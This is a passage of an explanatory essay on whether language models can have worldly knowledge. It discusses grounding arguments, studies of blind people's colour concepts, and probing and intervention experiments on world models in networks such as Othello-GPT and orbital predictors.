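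One such reason would be a discovery about what thinking is. People could once conceive of water without hydrogen, but chemists found that water contains hydrogen, so water without it is impossible. Scientists might similarly discover that all thinking consists of some process that requires senses. Chalmers sees no good candidate for such a process. Lawrence Barsalou and Jesse Prinz have argued that all human concepts, even mathematical ones, have a sensory basis. Chalmers replies that the evidence supports this for concepts such as red but not for concepts such as two, and that even Barsalou allows that AI systems might have concepts with no sensory basis. He gives much the same answer to those who tie all thought to the body, to action or to the environment. He finds it plausible that some thought depends on these things, but much less plausible that all of it does.

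A critic could say that we only seem to imagine a pure thinker. We may be imagining our own thoughts about numbers and leaving out the senses, although we may have first grasped numbers by counting things we could see and touch. Chalmers admits that his arguments are quick and far from conclusive. But to count against language models, premise 2 must be true of every possible thinker, and evidence about how humans think can't establish that.

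### What a thinker without senses would miss

Chalmers thinks a pure thinker, one without senses, could have thoughts about itself, logic and causes, and could even speculate that something outside it was causing its thoughts. It could not fully grasp the meanings of "red", "loud" or "painful", and perhaps not those of "walking" or "dancing". Its idea of space might be purely mathematical. It couldn't think about Barack Obama as we do, because that seems to require some connection with him, but it could form a description that happened to fit him.

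Language models differ from pure thinkers because they take in and produce text. Chalmers offers a closer comparison, a "pure thinker/talker", which understands language but has no other senses. By reading that Obama was president and comes from Hawaii, it could start to think about him, much as people do who have only read about him in newspapers. It would still have trouble with colours, and Chalmers compares it to Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment by Frank Jackson. Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows all the physical facts about colour, but has never seen red. She can use the word "red" knowledgeably but only partly understands it.

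Chalmers concludes only that a lack of senses is no reason by itself to deny that language models think. His argument does not show that they do think, and he leaves aside other arguments that they don't, such as those about consciousness and biology.

### From thinking to knowing

Chalmers says he is mainly asking what a being without senses could think, not what it would be justified in believing. But knowing something about the world takes more than being able to think about it. Suppose the tulips in a garden came out this morning. A knower might need senses to know this for any of three reasons. She might need them to acquire concepts such as tulip and red. She might need them to link her causally to the tulips, so that she believes they are out because they are out. Or she might need them for perceptual evidence, such as the sight of the tulips.

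A person can meet some of these requirements without the others. A woman who has seen many tulips and guesses that these are out has the concepts, but no causal link to what happened this morning. If a neighbour phones to tell her, she has the link but still hasn't seen them. Someone blind from birth who gets the same call also has the link, but may not fully grasp the colour the neighbour describes.

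Mathematical knowledge doesn't require perceptual evidence. Nobody observes that there are infinitely many primes. Euclid showed that if you multiply the primes in any finite list together and add one, the result has a prime factor that isn't on the list. Someone who follows the proof knows its conclusion is true. Most philosophers also think that numbers don't cause anything. If they are right, mathematical knowledge can't require a causal link to the fact known. A critic can reasonably limit these requirements to facts that could have been otherwise, such as facts about gardens, but she then can't conclude from language models' lack of senses that they know nothing at all.

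People seldom have perceptual evidence of a fact itself, even when the fact is about the world. Hardly anyone learned by looking that Canberra is the capital of Australia. A visitor can see the parliament building, but she relies on a sign or a guide to learn what it is. So if testimony can give knowledge, it is possible to know a fact without having perceived it.

The critic may reply that people at least perceive the testimony by hearing or reading it, whereas a text-only model receives tokens as strings of numbers. Chalmers suggests that a thinker/talker might receive sentences through "some form of linguistic telepathy". If the woman reliably got her neighbour's messages this way, it is hard to see why she would know less about the tulips than after a phone call. Her knowledge does seem to require that someone saw the tulips, but that person can be the neighbour, and a text-only model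 can also depend on people who have seen things.

People can also check what others tell them. The woman can walk over to the garden, while a text-only model can only receive more text. Cappelen and Dever reply that further testimony can settle doubts about earlier testimony, and that nobody can step outside all her evidence to compare it with the world. This is partly right. Historians check documents against other documents and know a good deal about events that nobody alive has seen. But if a hundred web pages have copied the same mistake, reading more of them won't help, and a single look might. A system limited to text is therefore more vulnerable to errors its sources share. It is in a better position on matters that many people have reported independently.

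### The symbol grounding problem and the octopus

A model can't learn anything from testimony unless the words mean something to it. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols in a computer could have meaning for the computer itself, and not just for the people who read them. He called this the symbol grounding problem. He gave the example of someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. She could look up word after word without learning what any of them meant. Harnad argued that some symbols must be connected to the world through the senses, as "red" is connected to seeing red.

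In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this line of thought to language models. In their thought experiment, two English speakers live on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English at first but is good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how one islander will answer the other. Then one islander invents a catapult and describes it to the other. The octopus has never seen anything on the islands and couldn't pick out a catapult from a row of objects. Bender and Koller conclude that it has not learned what the words mean. They also predict that a system that learns only from the form of language would fail a sensitive enough test.

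The prediction about tests depends on how much text the system has. The octopus overhears two people who mostly make small talk, whereas a language model's training text includes descriptions of catapults, histories of sieges and physics textbooks. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a capable enough reader could form hypotheses about what produced the text, as scientists do about things too small to see. They have no firm opinion about whether the octopus represents the catapult, and they concede that there is little direct evidence that language models form explicit hypotheses like these. Experiments on game boards, maps and physics test how much of the world a model recovers from text.

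But even an octopus that always answered well might not be talking about catapults. Cappelen and Dever think Bender and Koller set the standard for talking about something far too high, because people often refer to things they could not pick out. Someone who is completely wrong about who the logician Kurt Gödel was can still use his name to talk about him. Cappelen and Dever can write about the Tianzi mountains in China, where they have never been.

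These examples show that a speaker can use a particular word without being able to recognise what it stands for, but not that she could do this with every word she has. A person who can't recognise the Tianzi mountains has seen other mountains, or has at least climbed a hill, but the octopus has never encountered anything the islanders talk about. Harnad required only that some words connect directly to the senses, so the examples are consistent with his view.

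Cappelen and Dever also argue that the story shouldn't count for much. Hundreds of millions of people have used ChatGPT and found that it understands their questions, and Cappelen and Dever consider this much better evidence than a few theorists' reactions to a strange tale. They would start from ChatGPT's ability to tell us that Paris is the capital of France, conclude that it must meet whatever conditions there are for talking about Paris, and have philosophers work out what those conditions are. However, people who talked to Ned Block's imaginary machine, which looks up every reply in a giant table, would have the same impression of being understood, so the number of satisfied users doesn't show that the impression is correct.

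### Does text connect a model to the world?

A better reply to Bender and Koller is that text is connected to the world. Cats caused people to write about cats, and their writing affected the model's weights, so there is a causal chain from cats to the model, although it runs through human authors. Human perception also involves a chain, from the cat through light and the retina to the brain. Goldstein and Levinstein add that a state can represent something that didn't cause it. For example, a fall in air pressure causes both a barometer's reading and the storm that follows, and the reading represents the storm.

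A system can also inherit reference from a community of speakers. Chalmers adapts an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which a planet called Twin Earth is just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers is XYZ instead of H₂O. If two physically identical thinker/talkers, one on each planet, received exactly the same sentences, "water" would refer to H₂O for the one on Earth and to XYZ for the other, because the people who supplied their sentences were in contact with different liquids. Chalmers thinks language models, if they can refer to anything, could refer to water in the same way.

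A causal chain from a thing to a sentence about it isn't enough for knowledge. The false sentence "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is about Sydney, and a chain leads from the city to whoever wrote it. For an answer to express knowledge, the fact itself presumably has to help explain the answer. This condition is often met. Australia's parliament sat in Melbourne until 1927. If it had stayed there, people would have written that Melbourne was the capital, and training would have made "Melbourne" the likely answer. The connection is less dependable for facts that few people have written about. A model has no such connection to tulips that came out this morning unless someone tells it about them or it can look them up.

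A model doesn't know a fact merely because the fact helps explain its answer. If people had written "Melbourne", photocopies of their pages would contain "Melbourne" too, and a photocopier knows nothing. In *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, Titus (2024) proposes that a system understands meanings only if the meanings of its internal states help explain what it does. This condition would exclude the photocopier, and she argues that language models don't meet it either. A word's meaning correlates with where it tends to appear in text, so a system that tracks only where words appear can seem to understand them.

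Titus's condition seems reasonable, but whether a language model meets it depends on what happens inside the network. She agrees that examining networks' internal workings is a promising way to find out, though she did not think the research of the time gave strong evidence of understanding. Her argument differs from Harnad's, because a system with senses might fail her condition, and the condition itself does not rule out a system without them.

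### What do people born blind know about colour?

Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) found, in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, that people born blind understand colour in much the same way as sighted people. For instance, the blind participants understood that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why (National Eye Institute, 2021). If concepts of colour required sight, people who have never seen should know very little about colours. Philosophers since John Locke have often assumed something like this. They allowed that a person born blind could learn that marigolds are yellow, but only as an arbitrary fact, without any real understanding of colour.

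Inverse describes another experiment, in which Judy Kim and her colleagues tested what 20 blind and 20 sighted adults, all around 30 years old, knew about the appearance of animals. The participants ranked animals by size and height, sorted them into groups by shape, skin texture and colour, and picked the odd one out from a set. In most cases the two groups did equally well.

*Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* emphasises the differences between blind and sighted participants. Both groups judged elephants and rhinos to be larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows. In a separate study by Connolly and colleagues, most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruits and vegetables, but the blind participants did not use colour when asked to sort them into groups. Their knowledge of the colours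 seems to have had less influence on how they thought about fruit.

Many blind people also know how colours are related, for example that red is closer to orange than to green, according to *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from early in life also thought of red as heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people did.

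A blind woman who can explain why two bananas are probably the same colour clearly knows that bananas are yellow. She may not know what yellow looks like, but that is a different piece of knowledge. Her grasp of the concept may be partial, as Chalmers says of Mary, but it is enough for her to know many facts. So never having seen yellow doesn't by itself prevent a text-only model from knowing that bananas are yellow.

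However, people born blind have other senses. They can feel a banana's shape and skin, and they know from touch that an object's surface has properties. This may be what allows them to make sense of what others say about colour. So experiments with blind people show that someone can know a lot about what a sense detects without having that sense, but not that a system with no senses could know the same things. Psychologists can't test this on people, which is partly why they have become interested in language models.

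### Colours and smells in language models

Early experiments on perceptual concepts in language models were mostly about colour. In 2021, Abdou and colleagues compared text-only models' representations of colour words with people's judgements of how similar the colours are. Goldstein and Levinstein report that the two matched to some degree, so colours that look alike to people tended to have similar representations in the models.

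The following year, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested GPT-3, a text-only model made by OpenAI. Three numbers can describe a colour on a screen: the amounts of red, green and blue light. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few examples that paired numbers with the names of reddish colours, and it could predict which numbers went with the names of blues. GPT-3 might have memorised such pairs from web pages, so they also tested it on systematically altered versions of the colour space.

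These results suggest that text contains a good deal of information about how colours are related. But different things can share the same pattern of relations. If every colour moved the same distance round a colour wheel, each would still have the same neighbours. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that structure alone may not settle what a representation is about, and that something else must connect it to actual colours. The causal chain through human authors could do this.

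*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) covers far more than colour. The study used existing ratings of about 4,442 words on 18 scales, taken from two surveys of 829 and 3,500 people. Seven of the scales, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, were not directly about the senses or movement. Six were about the senses, including how much people experience a flower by smelling it. The other five were about movement, including how much people experience a thing through actions of the hands or feet.

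Xu and colleagues gave four models nearly the same instructions and ran each model four times. For each scale, they checked whether a model's ratings resembled an individual person's less than two people's ratings resembled each other. The table counts the scales on which they found no evidence that the model's ratings were less similar.

| Model | Trained on | Other scales (7) | Senses (6) | Movement (5) |
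|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The two text-only models fell short of this standard on every scale for the senses and movement, which is good evidence that they had not learned something about human sensory experience. It is less clear that they lacked knowledge of flowers. The scales measure how people experience things, so a model that gives inaccurate ratings is mistaken about people's experience, but it might still know that roses have a scent and that florists sell them. All four models date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

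*The Grounding Gap* (2026) tested 21 newer models on abstract concepts. When people list the properties of an abstract idea, they often mention bodily sensations, emotions and social situations. The study found a large and consistent gap between the models' lists and people's. But it also found that Google's Gemma models contain features related to sensation, movement, internal states and social life. So these models seem to have had some of the relevant information, even though they did not produce lists like people's. They are a little like the blind participants who could name the colours of fruits but did not sort by them.

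### Would images be enough?

The effect of training on images is hard to isolate. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of Xu and colleagues' study, compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4. For ratings of how much people experience a thing by seeing it, the correlation with human ratings was 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 for GPT-4, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For ratings of how easy a thing is to imagine, it rose from 0.26 to 0.91. Across the 18 scales, those more closely associated with vision generally improved more (a correlation of 0.77), as one would expect if training on images were responsible.

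But Xu and colleagues point out that OpenAI had published little about how the two models differed. GPT-4 was better at many things, and it also improved on foot and leg actions, from 0.38 to 0.58. In the 2025 study, models trained on images were closer to people on scales related to vision, but Gemini met the stricter standard on none of the 11 sensory and movement scales. Images probably helped, but they can't fully explain GPT-4's results. A cleaner test would compare two models that differed only in whether their training included images.

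Images seem to matter less for answering questions in words. Chalmers notes that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-4 usually scored the same or nearly the same on standardised exams with and without its ability to process images. He also argues that a powerful text-only model should do as well as a multimodal one if it receives the same information, for example as written descriptions of every image. In both cases the network processes sequences of numbers. He is tentatively inclined to think that a text-only model that handled such descriptions well enough might count as sensing in a way.

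Whether a multimodal model would satisfy those who demand senses depends on why they demand them. If they want a causal link to the world that doesn't depend on what people choose to describe, photographs provide one, since a photograph of a garden can record a snail that nobody noticed. If they want perceptual evidence, old photographs of tulips can't show whether the tulips in a particular garden opened this morning, but a camera in the garden could supply that evidence to the model. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that even a successful argument against text-only models would achieve little, because models of much the same design can also take in images.

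Other critics think a camera would not be enough. The psychologists Brenden Lake and Gregory Murphy hold that the meanings of words must be grounded in action as well as perception. A robot might satisfy them, and Google's PaLM-E already connects a language model to a robotic arm that can pick a bag of crisps off a counter. Goddu, Noë and Thompson would also require the robot to have goals of its own. Titus argues that her objections apply to multimodal systems too, since a system can use statistical links between images and captions without understanding either. And if grasping the concept of red requires having consciously experienced red, a camera will help only if the model has conscious experiences, and Chalmers thinks it is far from obvious that it does.

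## Do models trained on text represent the world that the text describes?

Yildirim and Paul hold that worldly knowledge requires a world model, and they leave open whether a system could acquire one from text alone, without cameras or robot arms. If a language model used a world model to answer questions, its knowledge would be closer to a person's than if it answered well without one. Since 2022, researchers have searched for world models inside neural networks. The most thorough studies are of small networks trained on game moves, driving directions or planetary positions, because in those domains we know exactly what a correct world model would contain.

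### Structure-preserving mappings

Yildirim and Paul call a structure-preserving mapping homomorphic. A mapping preserves a relation if, whenever the relation holds between things in the world, a corresponding relation holds between the items that stand for them. Suppose four towns lie along a straight road: Ashby at 0 km, Barton at 10 km, Colby at 30 km and Denham at 70 km. Someone sketches them on a line at 0, 1, 4 and 9 cm.

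| Pair of towns | By road | On the sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Ashby and Barton | 10 km | 1 cm |
| Barton and Colby | 20 km | 3 cm |
| Ashby and Colby | 30 km | 4 cm |
| Colby and Denham | 40 km | 5 cm |
| Barton and Denham | 60 km | 8 cm |
| Ashby and Denham | 70 km | 9 cm |

The distances come in the same order in both columns, so the sketch preserves the relation "closer together than". Someone who has never been there can use it to work out that Ashby is closer to Colby than Colby is to Denham. But the sketch doesn't preserve ratios. By road, Colby is twice as far from Barton as Ashby is, but on paper it is three times as far. If the labels for Barton and Colby were swapped, even the order would be wrong, because Ashby and Colby would look like the closest pair.

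A world model must do more than preserve structure, because with enough freedom to choose what stands for what, we can find almost any structure in almost anything. Yildirim and Paul also require the representation to capture causes in a form that is efficient to compute with.

### Decoding and intervention

To find out what a network represents, researchers usually begin by decoding its activations with the same kind of probes they use to look for beliefs. They train a probe on the activations for inputs where they know some fact, such as whether a certain square of a game board is empty, and test it on new inputs. If it does much better than a similar probe on a network with random weights, training the network has made information about the fact easier to find in the activations.

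A probe's success doesn't show that the network uses the information. You could probably learn to judge how full a lift is from the sound of its motor, but the lift's controls don't respond to the sound. A powerful probe may also compute some of the information itself. The moves in a board game determine the position, so if a network stored only the moves, a powerful enough probe could calculate the position from them.

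Researchers therefore intervene on the activations. For example, they edit them until the probe classifies a black disc as white, then compare the model's output with what would be correct if the disc were white. The output has to change in that particular way, because random damage to a network also changes its output.

### Othello-GPT

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used both methods on a small transformer called Othello-GPT. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li and colleagues turned each game into a list of the squares played and trained the network to predict the next square. They didn't give it the rules or tell it that there was a board.

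One version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another on about 112,000 championship games. In new games, the first version's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time and the second's 5.17%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorisation can't explain this, because Li and colleagues trained a further version without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, and its top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

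Linear probes, which add up weighted activations, misclassified more than 20% of the squares. A probe with an extra layer misclassified only 1.7%, compared with about 26% when Li and colleagues used the same kind of probe on an untrained network. They then edited the network's activations for 2,000 positions to change the colour of one disc in each. This reduced the average number of errors in the network's list of legal moves, judged against the altered board, from 2.68 to 0.12. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

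The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, says the original decoding results did not impress her, because the more powerful probe might itself have been calculating the board. She changed her mind after a follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, in which Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled the discs "mine" and "yours", according to whose turn it was, instead of black and white. With these labels, a linear probe read up to 99.6% of squares correctly. They could also flip a disc by adding a fixed set of numbers to the activations, which left an average of only 0.10 errors in the predicted moves.

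Nanda and colleagues found, however, that in the second half of a game the network often computes the legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough once few squares are empty, although changing the network's representation of the board late in the game still changed the predicted moves. Mitchell also describes 2024 work by student researchers, who found that the network computes the board with a large collection of local rules. One neuron, for instance, responds when someone has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and helps to update three squares. Individual rules are sometimes wrong, but together they nearly always give the right board.

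A representation can preserve the structure of a board even if a jumble of rules produces it, so the students' finding doesn't undermine the evidence from the interventions. The finding does suggest that the network lacks the efficiency that Yildirim and Paul require. Mitchell adds that rules this specific would be hard to adapt to a ten-by-ten board, on which a person who knew the game could start playing at once.

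The original result seems to be robust. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, on Othello moves, and report that all seven learned the layout of the board. An unsupervised method matched the models' representations to the board with up to 99% accuracy. This extends the finding to other network designs, but gives little evidence about what a model learns from ordinary writing.

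### Good directions from a bad map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, found that a network can do well on decoding tests without having a coherent world model. They used the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan to generate directions on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, then trained transformers to predict the next turn. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered street lengths, and a third from random routes.

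The networks gave valid routes between new pairs of places 96–99% of the time. The one trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time. Probes could also identify the taxi's current intersection from each network's activations more than 90% of the time.

But suppose two taxis with the same destination reach the same corner by different streets. The same onward routes are open to both, so a network with an accurate map should accept the same continuations for each. On a test of this, where 1 is perfect, the two networks trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 and 0.05, and the one trained on random routes scored 0.50. Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map that best fitted this last network's directions, and it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. When they added errors to correct directions at the network's own error rate,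 the reconstructed map looked much more like Manhattan, so occasional slips can't explain the difference.

The networks also handled detours badly. Vafa and colleagues sometimes replaced a network's chosen turn with the legal turn it ranked lowest. When they did this at 1% of steps, the share of valid routes from the network trained on altered street lengths fell from 96% to 64%. At 10% of steps, it fell to 4%. The training data for the shortest-route networks contained no recoveries from wrong turns, so lack of practice explains some of the failure. But a driver with a good map can find a way around a closed street without having practised that detour.

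The network trained on random routes did much better, still giving valid directions about half the time when detours came at 75% of steps. Similarly, the version of Othello-GPT trained on random moves did well on comparable tests, while the one trained on championship games did badly. Random training data include situations that good players and sensible drivers avoid, so they reveal more of the rules. This is a reason for caution about chatbots, because people seldom write at random, and their text may leave out much of what a reader would need to reconstruct the world it describes.

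### Predicting orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravitation:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. One can predict a planet's position very accurately from its elliptical orbit without knowing anything about forces.

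Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit). They then trained it on some examples of the forces on planets and had it predict the rest. If the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, it should have needed few examples, but its predictions were poor.

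A program that searches for formulas to fit data found a different wrong law for each of five samples of solar systems. In one of these laws, F is proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) and doesn't depend on the distance between the bodies. The same program found Newton's law when it analysed the predictions of a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

Vafa and colleagues also retested networks trained on Othello. They gave each one a few examples of an arbitrary labelling of boards and checked whether it gave the same label to different games that led to the same board. The transformer scored 0.70 out of 1, about the same as a transformer with no earlier training on Othello. But when the task was to say which colour had more discs, earlier training raised accuracy from 75% to 96%. The transformer had therefore learned something about the board that it could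 reuse in some new tasks, but not all.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues argue in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) that the set-up partly caused the orbital result. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. The network therefore had to learn which positions were near one another, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, added noise during training to make the predictions more stable, and varied how many past positions the network could use.

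| Past positions available | How well a probe could read the force (R²) | How well a probe could read the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The mechanics explain the difference. If the time between observations, Δt, is short, then:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

A network given only two positions needs the acceleration, which is proportional to the force, to predict the third. A network given a hundred positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. Fitting an ellipse gave more accurate predictions.

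Liu and colleagues think real scientific understanding requires representing the force, and for causal questions they are surely right. You can't work out from an ellipse alone what would happen if the sun lost half its mass. But the ellipse preserves the structure of the orbit, so the network that fitted ellipses did represent something about the planets. Liu and colleagues' evidence is also limited. They decoded the forces without intervening on the network, so we don't know whether it used them, and they gave every sun the same mass, so they could not test whether the network had learned how force depends on mass.

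### Can a system learn about causes from passive data?

Goddu, Noë and Thompson object that prediction can't teach a system what it is to make something happen. The first orbital experiment fits this objection well, since the network was trained on millions of orbits and did not learn gravity. Newton couldn't move the planets either, but he had spent his life pushing and dropping other things.

A language model also has records of what happened when other people pushed and dropped things. Suppose that storms occur on 10% of all days but on 80% of days when a barometer's needle falls. A network trained only on readings and weather reports would learn to expect a storm after any low reading. Now add reports by people who pushed the needle down on randomly chosen days, only 10% of which had storms. To predict both kinds of text, the network needs two probabilities:

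P(storm | the text says that the needle fell) = 0.8

P(storm | the text says that someone pushed the needle down) = 0.1

The second is the probability of a storm after an intervention. The network can learn it from text by someone who intervened and wrote down the result. But it might learn the two numbers as unrelated facts and still predict a storm when someone carries the barometer up a mountain, where the needle falls because the air is thinner. If it had learned why the needle usually falls before storms, it could get the mountain case right too.

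In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Andrew Lampinen and colleagues studied whether systems can generalise in this way. They trained artificial agents to imitate an expert who experimented to find out which variables affected which, then used the results to reach a goal. When the agents could act for themselves, they experimented and used causal links that had not appeared in their training data. Language models did something similar after seeing a few examples of experiments with explanations.

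This is good evidence that a system can learn how to investigate causes from a record of someone else's actions. It doesn't show that a system could learn the same thing from data in which nobody intervenes, like the lights on the wall in Goddu and colleagues' example. Goddu and colleagues could still reply that a reader must already be an agent to understand such records. The experiments don't refute that claim, but they make it harder to say what a system that only reads couldn't do.

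### What about large language models?

The small networks are mostly of historical interest as evidence about today's chatbots. They showed that learning to predict can produce a world model and that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee one. Yildirim and Paul give reasons not to assume that Othello-GPT's success carries over to ordinary language. It trained on a huge number of games in a tiny world, and every square on the board had its own token. Ordinary writing covers its subjects much less thoroughly, and its words don't correspond to things as neatly.

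Larger models had similar problems when Vafa, Chen and colleagues tested them in 2024 on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fully specified the arrangement. Another test used different sets of clues that left exactly the same arrangements possible, so a model should accept the same further clues after each set. GPT-4 scored only 0.21 out of 1 on this test, and the best of the eight models scored 0.53.

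In Othello, the list of legal moves reveals most of the board. A network that keeps only what it needs to predict legal moves might therefore look like one that represents the whole board whether or not its task requires it. In *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, Li, Cao and Cheung designed a task that distinguishes the two. They described containers and their contents in words and asked language models, including versions of Llama and Mistral, to move the objects into a different arrangement. Models that did reasonably well tended to keep information that helped them reach the goal, such as which object to move next, and to lose the rest. This is roughly what Yildirim and Paul predicted when they suggested that a network will represent the world only as far as its tasks require.

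Research on arithmetic has also had mixed results. Kvinge, Coda and colleagues, in *Probing the Limits of Mathematical World Models in LLMs*, found that language models stored a good deal of information about numbers, such as their divisors. The models sometimes represented a mathematical space accurately, but these representations tended to cover only a small region of it and were not robust.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues included a small test of three large models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun, with an "outcome" for ten of them, and asked it to predict the other outcomes. The outcomes were the gravitational forces, but the prompt didn't say so. In their sample prompt, an outcome of 2.908 × 10⁻⁵ appears when the planet is 26.99 units from the sun. By the end it is 25.62 units away,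 so the inverse-square law gives:

2.908 × 10⁻⁵ × (26.99 / 25.62)² ≈ 3.23 × 10⁻⁵

The calculation is easy for anyone who recognises the outcomes as forces. Most of the models' predictions were poor, although all three models could almost certainly have stated Newton's law if asked. So a model, like many physics students, can have the law as instrumental knowledge and fail to apply it when nobody mentions gravity. The test is weak evidence about what the best current models can do, because it covered only five solar systems and newer models have since replaced all three.

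### Is having a world model a matter of degree?

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Mitchell describes a scale proposed by the computer scientist Jacob Andreas, which ranks models by the questions they can help answer. A table of stored answers ranks lowest. A map of the solar system ranks above it, and shows which planet is closest to the sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, ranks higher still, and also shows where the planets will be next month. A simulator that includes gravity ranks highest, and can show how the Earth's orbit would change if the sun were heavier.

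Othello-GPT has at least an orrery of the board, since it tracks how the position changes and uses the result. The interventions make this one of the best-supported claims that any network has a world model, though the model covers only a board with 64 squares. The orbital network that fitted ellipses is also like an orrery. The one given only two past positions may be closer to a simulator, if it uses the forces that the probe found. The taxi networks gave very good directions, but their representation of the streets was much worse than a street map.

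The evidence that large language models represent the world is strongest for simple maps. Liu and colleagues cite work by Gurnee and Tegmark, who extracted a rough map of the world from a language model's representations of place names. Mitchell thinks models' ability to keep track of who is doing what in a story may be like an orrery, but she knows of little evidence that they have anything like a detailed causal simulator. On present evidence, it is reasonable to think that language models represent some spatial relations and some of the situations in a story, but it is much less clear that they represent how physical objects affect one another.

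So having a world model is a matter of degree, but no single scale captures all the differences. A representation can preserve more or less structure, cover more or fewer situations, include causes or leave them out, and be easy or hard to use for a new task. Which of the two orbital networks has the better world model therefore depends on the question. The one that fitted ellipses predicted positions better, but the one with the forces would be more useful for working out the effect of a heavier sun.

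A model can therefore have a world model and still lack worldly knowledge of a particular fact, because Yildirim and Paul require the system to use its world model to grasp that particular proposition. A chatbot might have a good internal map that puts Canberra between Sydney and Melbourne, but which city is the capital is a political fact that can't be worked out from locations. To have worldly knowledge that Canberra is the capital, the chatbot would also need to represent something about governments and use that representation when it answers.

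## Is human knowledge the right benchmark?

Yildirim and Paul explain worldly knowledge by describing what people have, and then ask how much of it a language model might share. Even if a chatbot's grasp of the fact that Canberra is the capital of Australia falls well short of a person's, it doesn't follow that the chatbot fails to know the fact, unless human knowledge is the right benchmark.

### Three roles for human knowledge

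Human knowledge could be the paradigm that fixes what "know" means, because people learn the word from cases in which other people know things. It could also set the standard, so that nothing counts as knowing a fact unless it knows the fact as well as a person does, or in the same way. Or it could supply the tests, as when engineers give a model an exam written for medical students.

Human knowledge can play some of these roles without playing the others. James Watt based the unit of horsepower on the work a horse could do, but an engine can have half a horsepower, and nobody tests it by giving it a horse's job. Horses fixed the meaning of the term without setting a minimum or providing the test. Similarly, someone who learned "know" from human cases can accept that a dog knows where its bowl is. Goddu, Noë and Thompson require a knower to resemble people in having goals of its own, but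 a model's passing a bar exam would not persuade them. An engineer might use the same exam without caring whether the model resembles a lawyer.

### Why use people as the benchmark?

It is hard to see how anyone could test a theory of knowledge without human cases. Gettier's coin example refuted the three-part analysis because readers could tell that Smith, a person in an ordinary situation, didn't know that the man who would get the job had ten coins in his pocket. This is a good reason to treat human knowledge as the paradigm, but not to make it the standard that other systems must meet. People who learn what knowledge is from human cases could later discover it in a system unlike humans, just as a child who learns "bird" from sparrows and robins can later discover that penguins are birds.

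Another reason is that we know how people tend to fail. A pupil who says that the capital of Australia is Canberra will probably deny that it is Sydney, and one who gets it wrong has probably picked a bigger city. Calling a machine a knower leads listeners to expect the same kinds of mistakes, and if it makes different ones, they may rely on it in the wrong places. This is a reason to be careful about saying that chatbots know things, but it doesn't show that they don't, and a warning about their unusual mistakes might work just as well.

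Some philosophers hold that a knower must be answerable for what it claims. If a woman says she knows a country's capital, others can ask how she knows, and she should give grounds or withdraw the claim. Shanahan writes that a bare language model cannot fully take part in the "human language game of truth", because it doesn't inhabit the world its users share. Hila (2025), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, makes answerability a duty of rational agents, who should understand why a claim counts as true or, failing that, assess how reliable its source is. Hila thinks language models do neither, but that they reliably pass on information whose grounds people established earlier.

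A chatbot can give reasons for an answer and withdraw it when challenged, though it has no reputation to lose. The more serious difficulty is that if answerability is a condition of all knowledge, we have to deny that a two-year-old knows where the biscuits are, because nobody expects her to defend the claim.

### Knowledge across species

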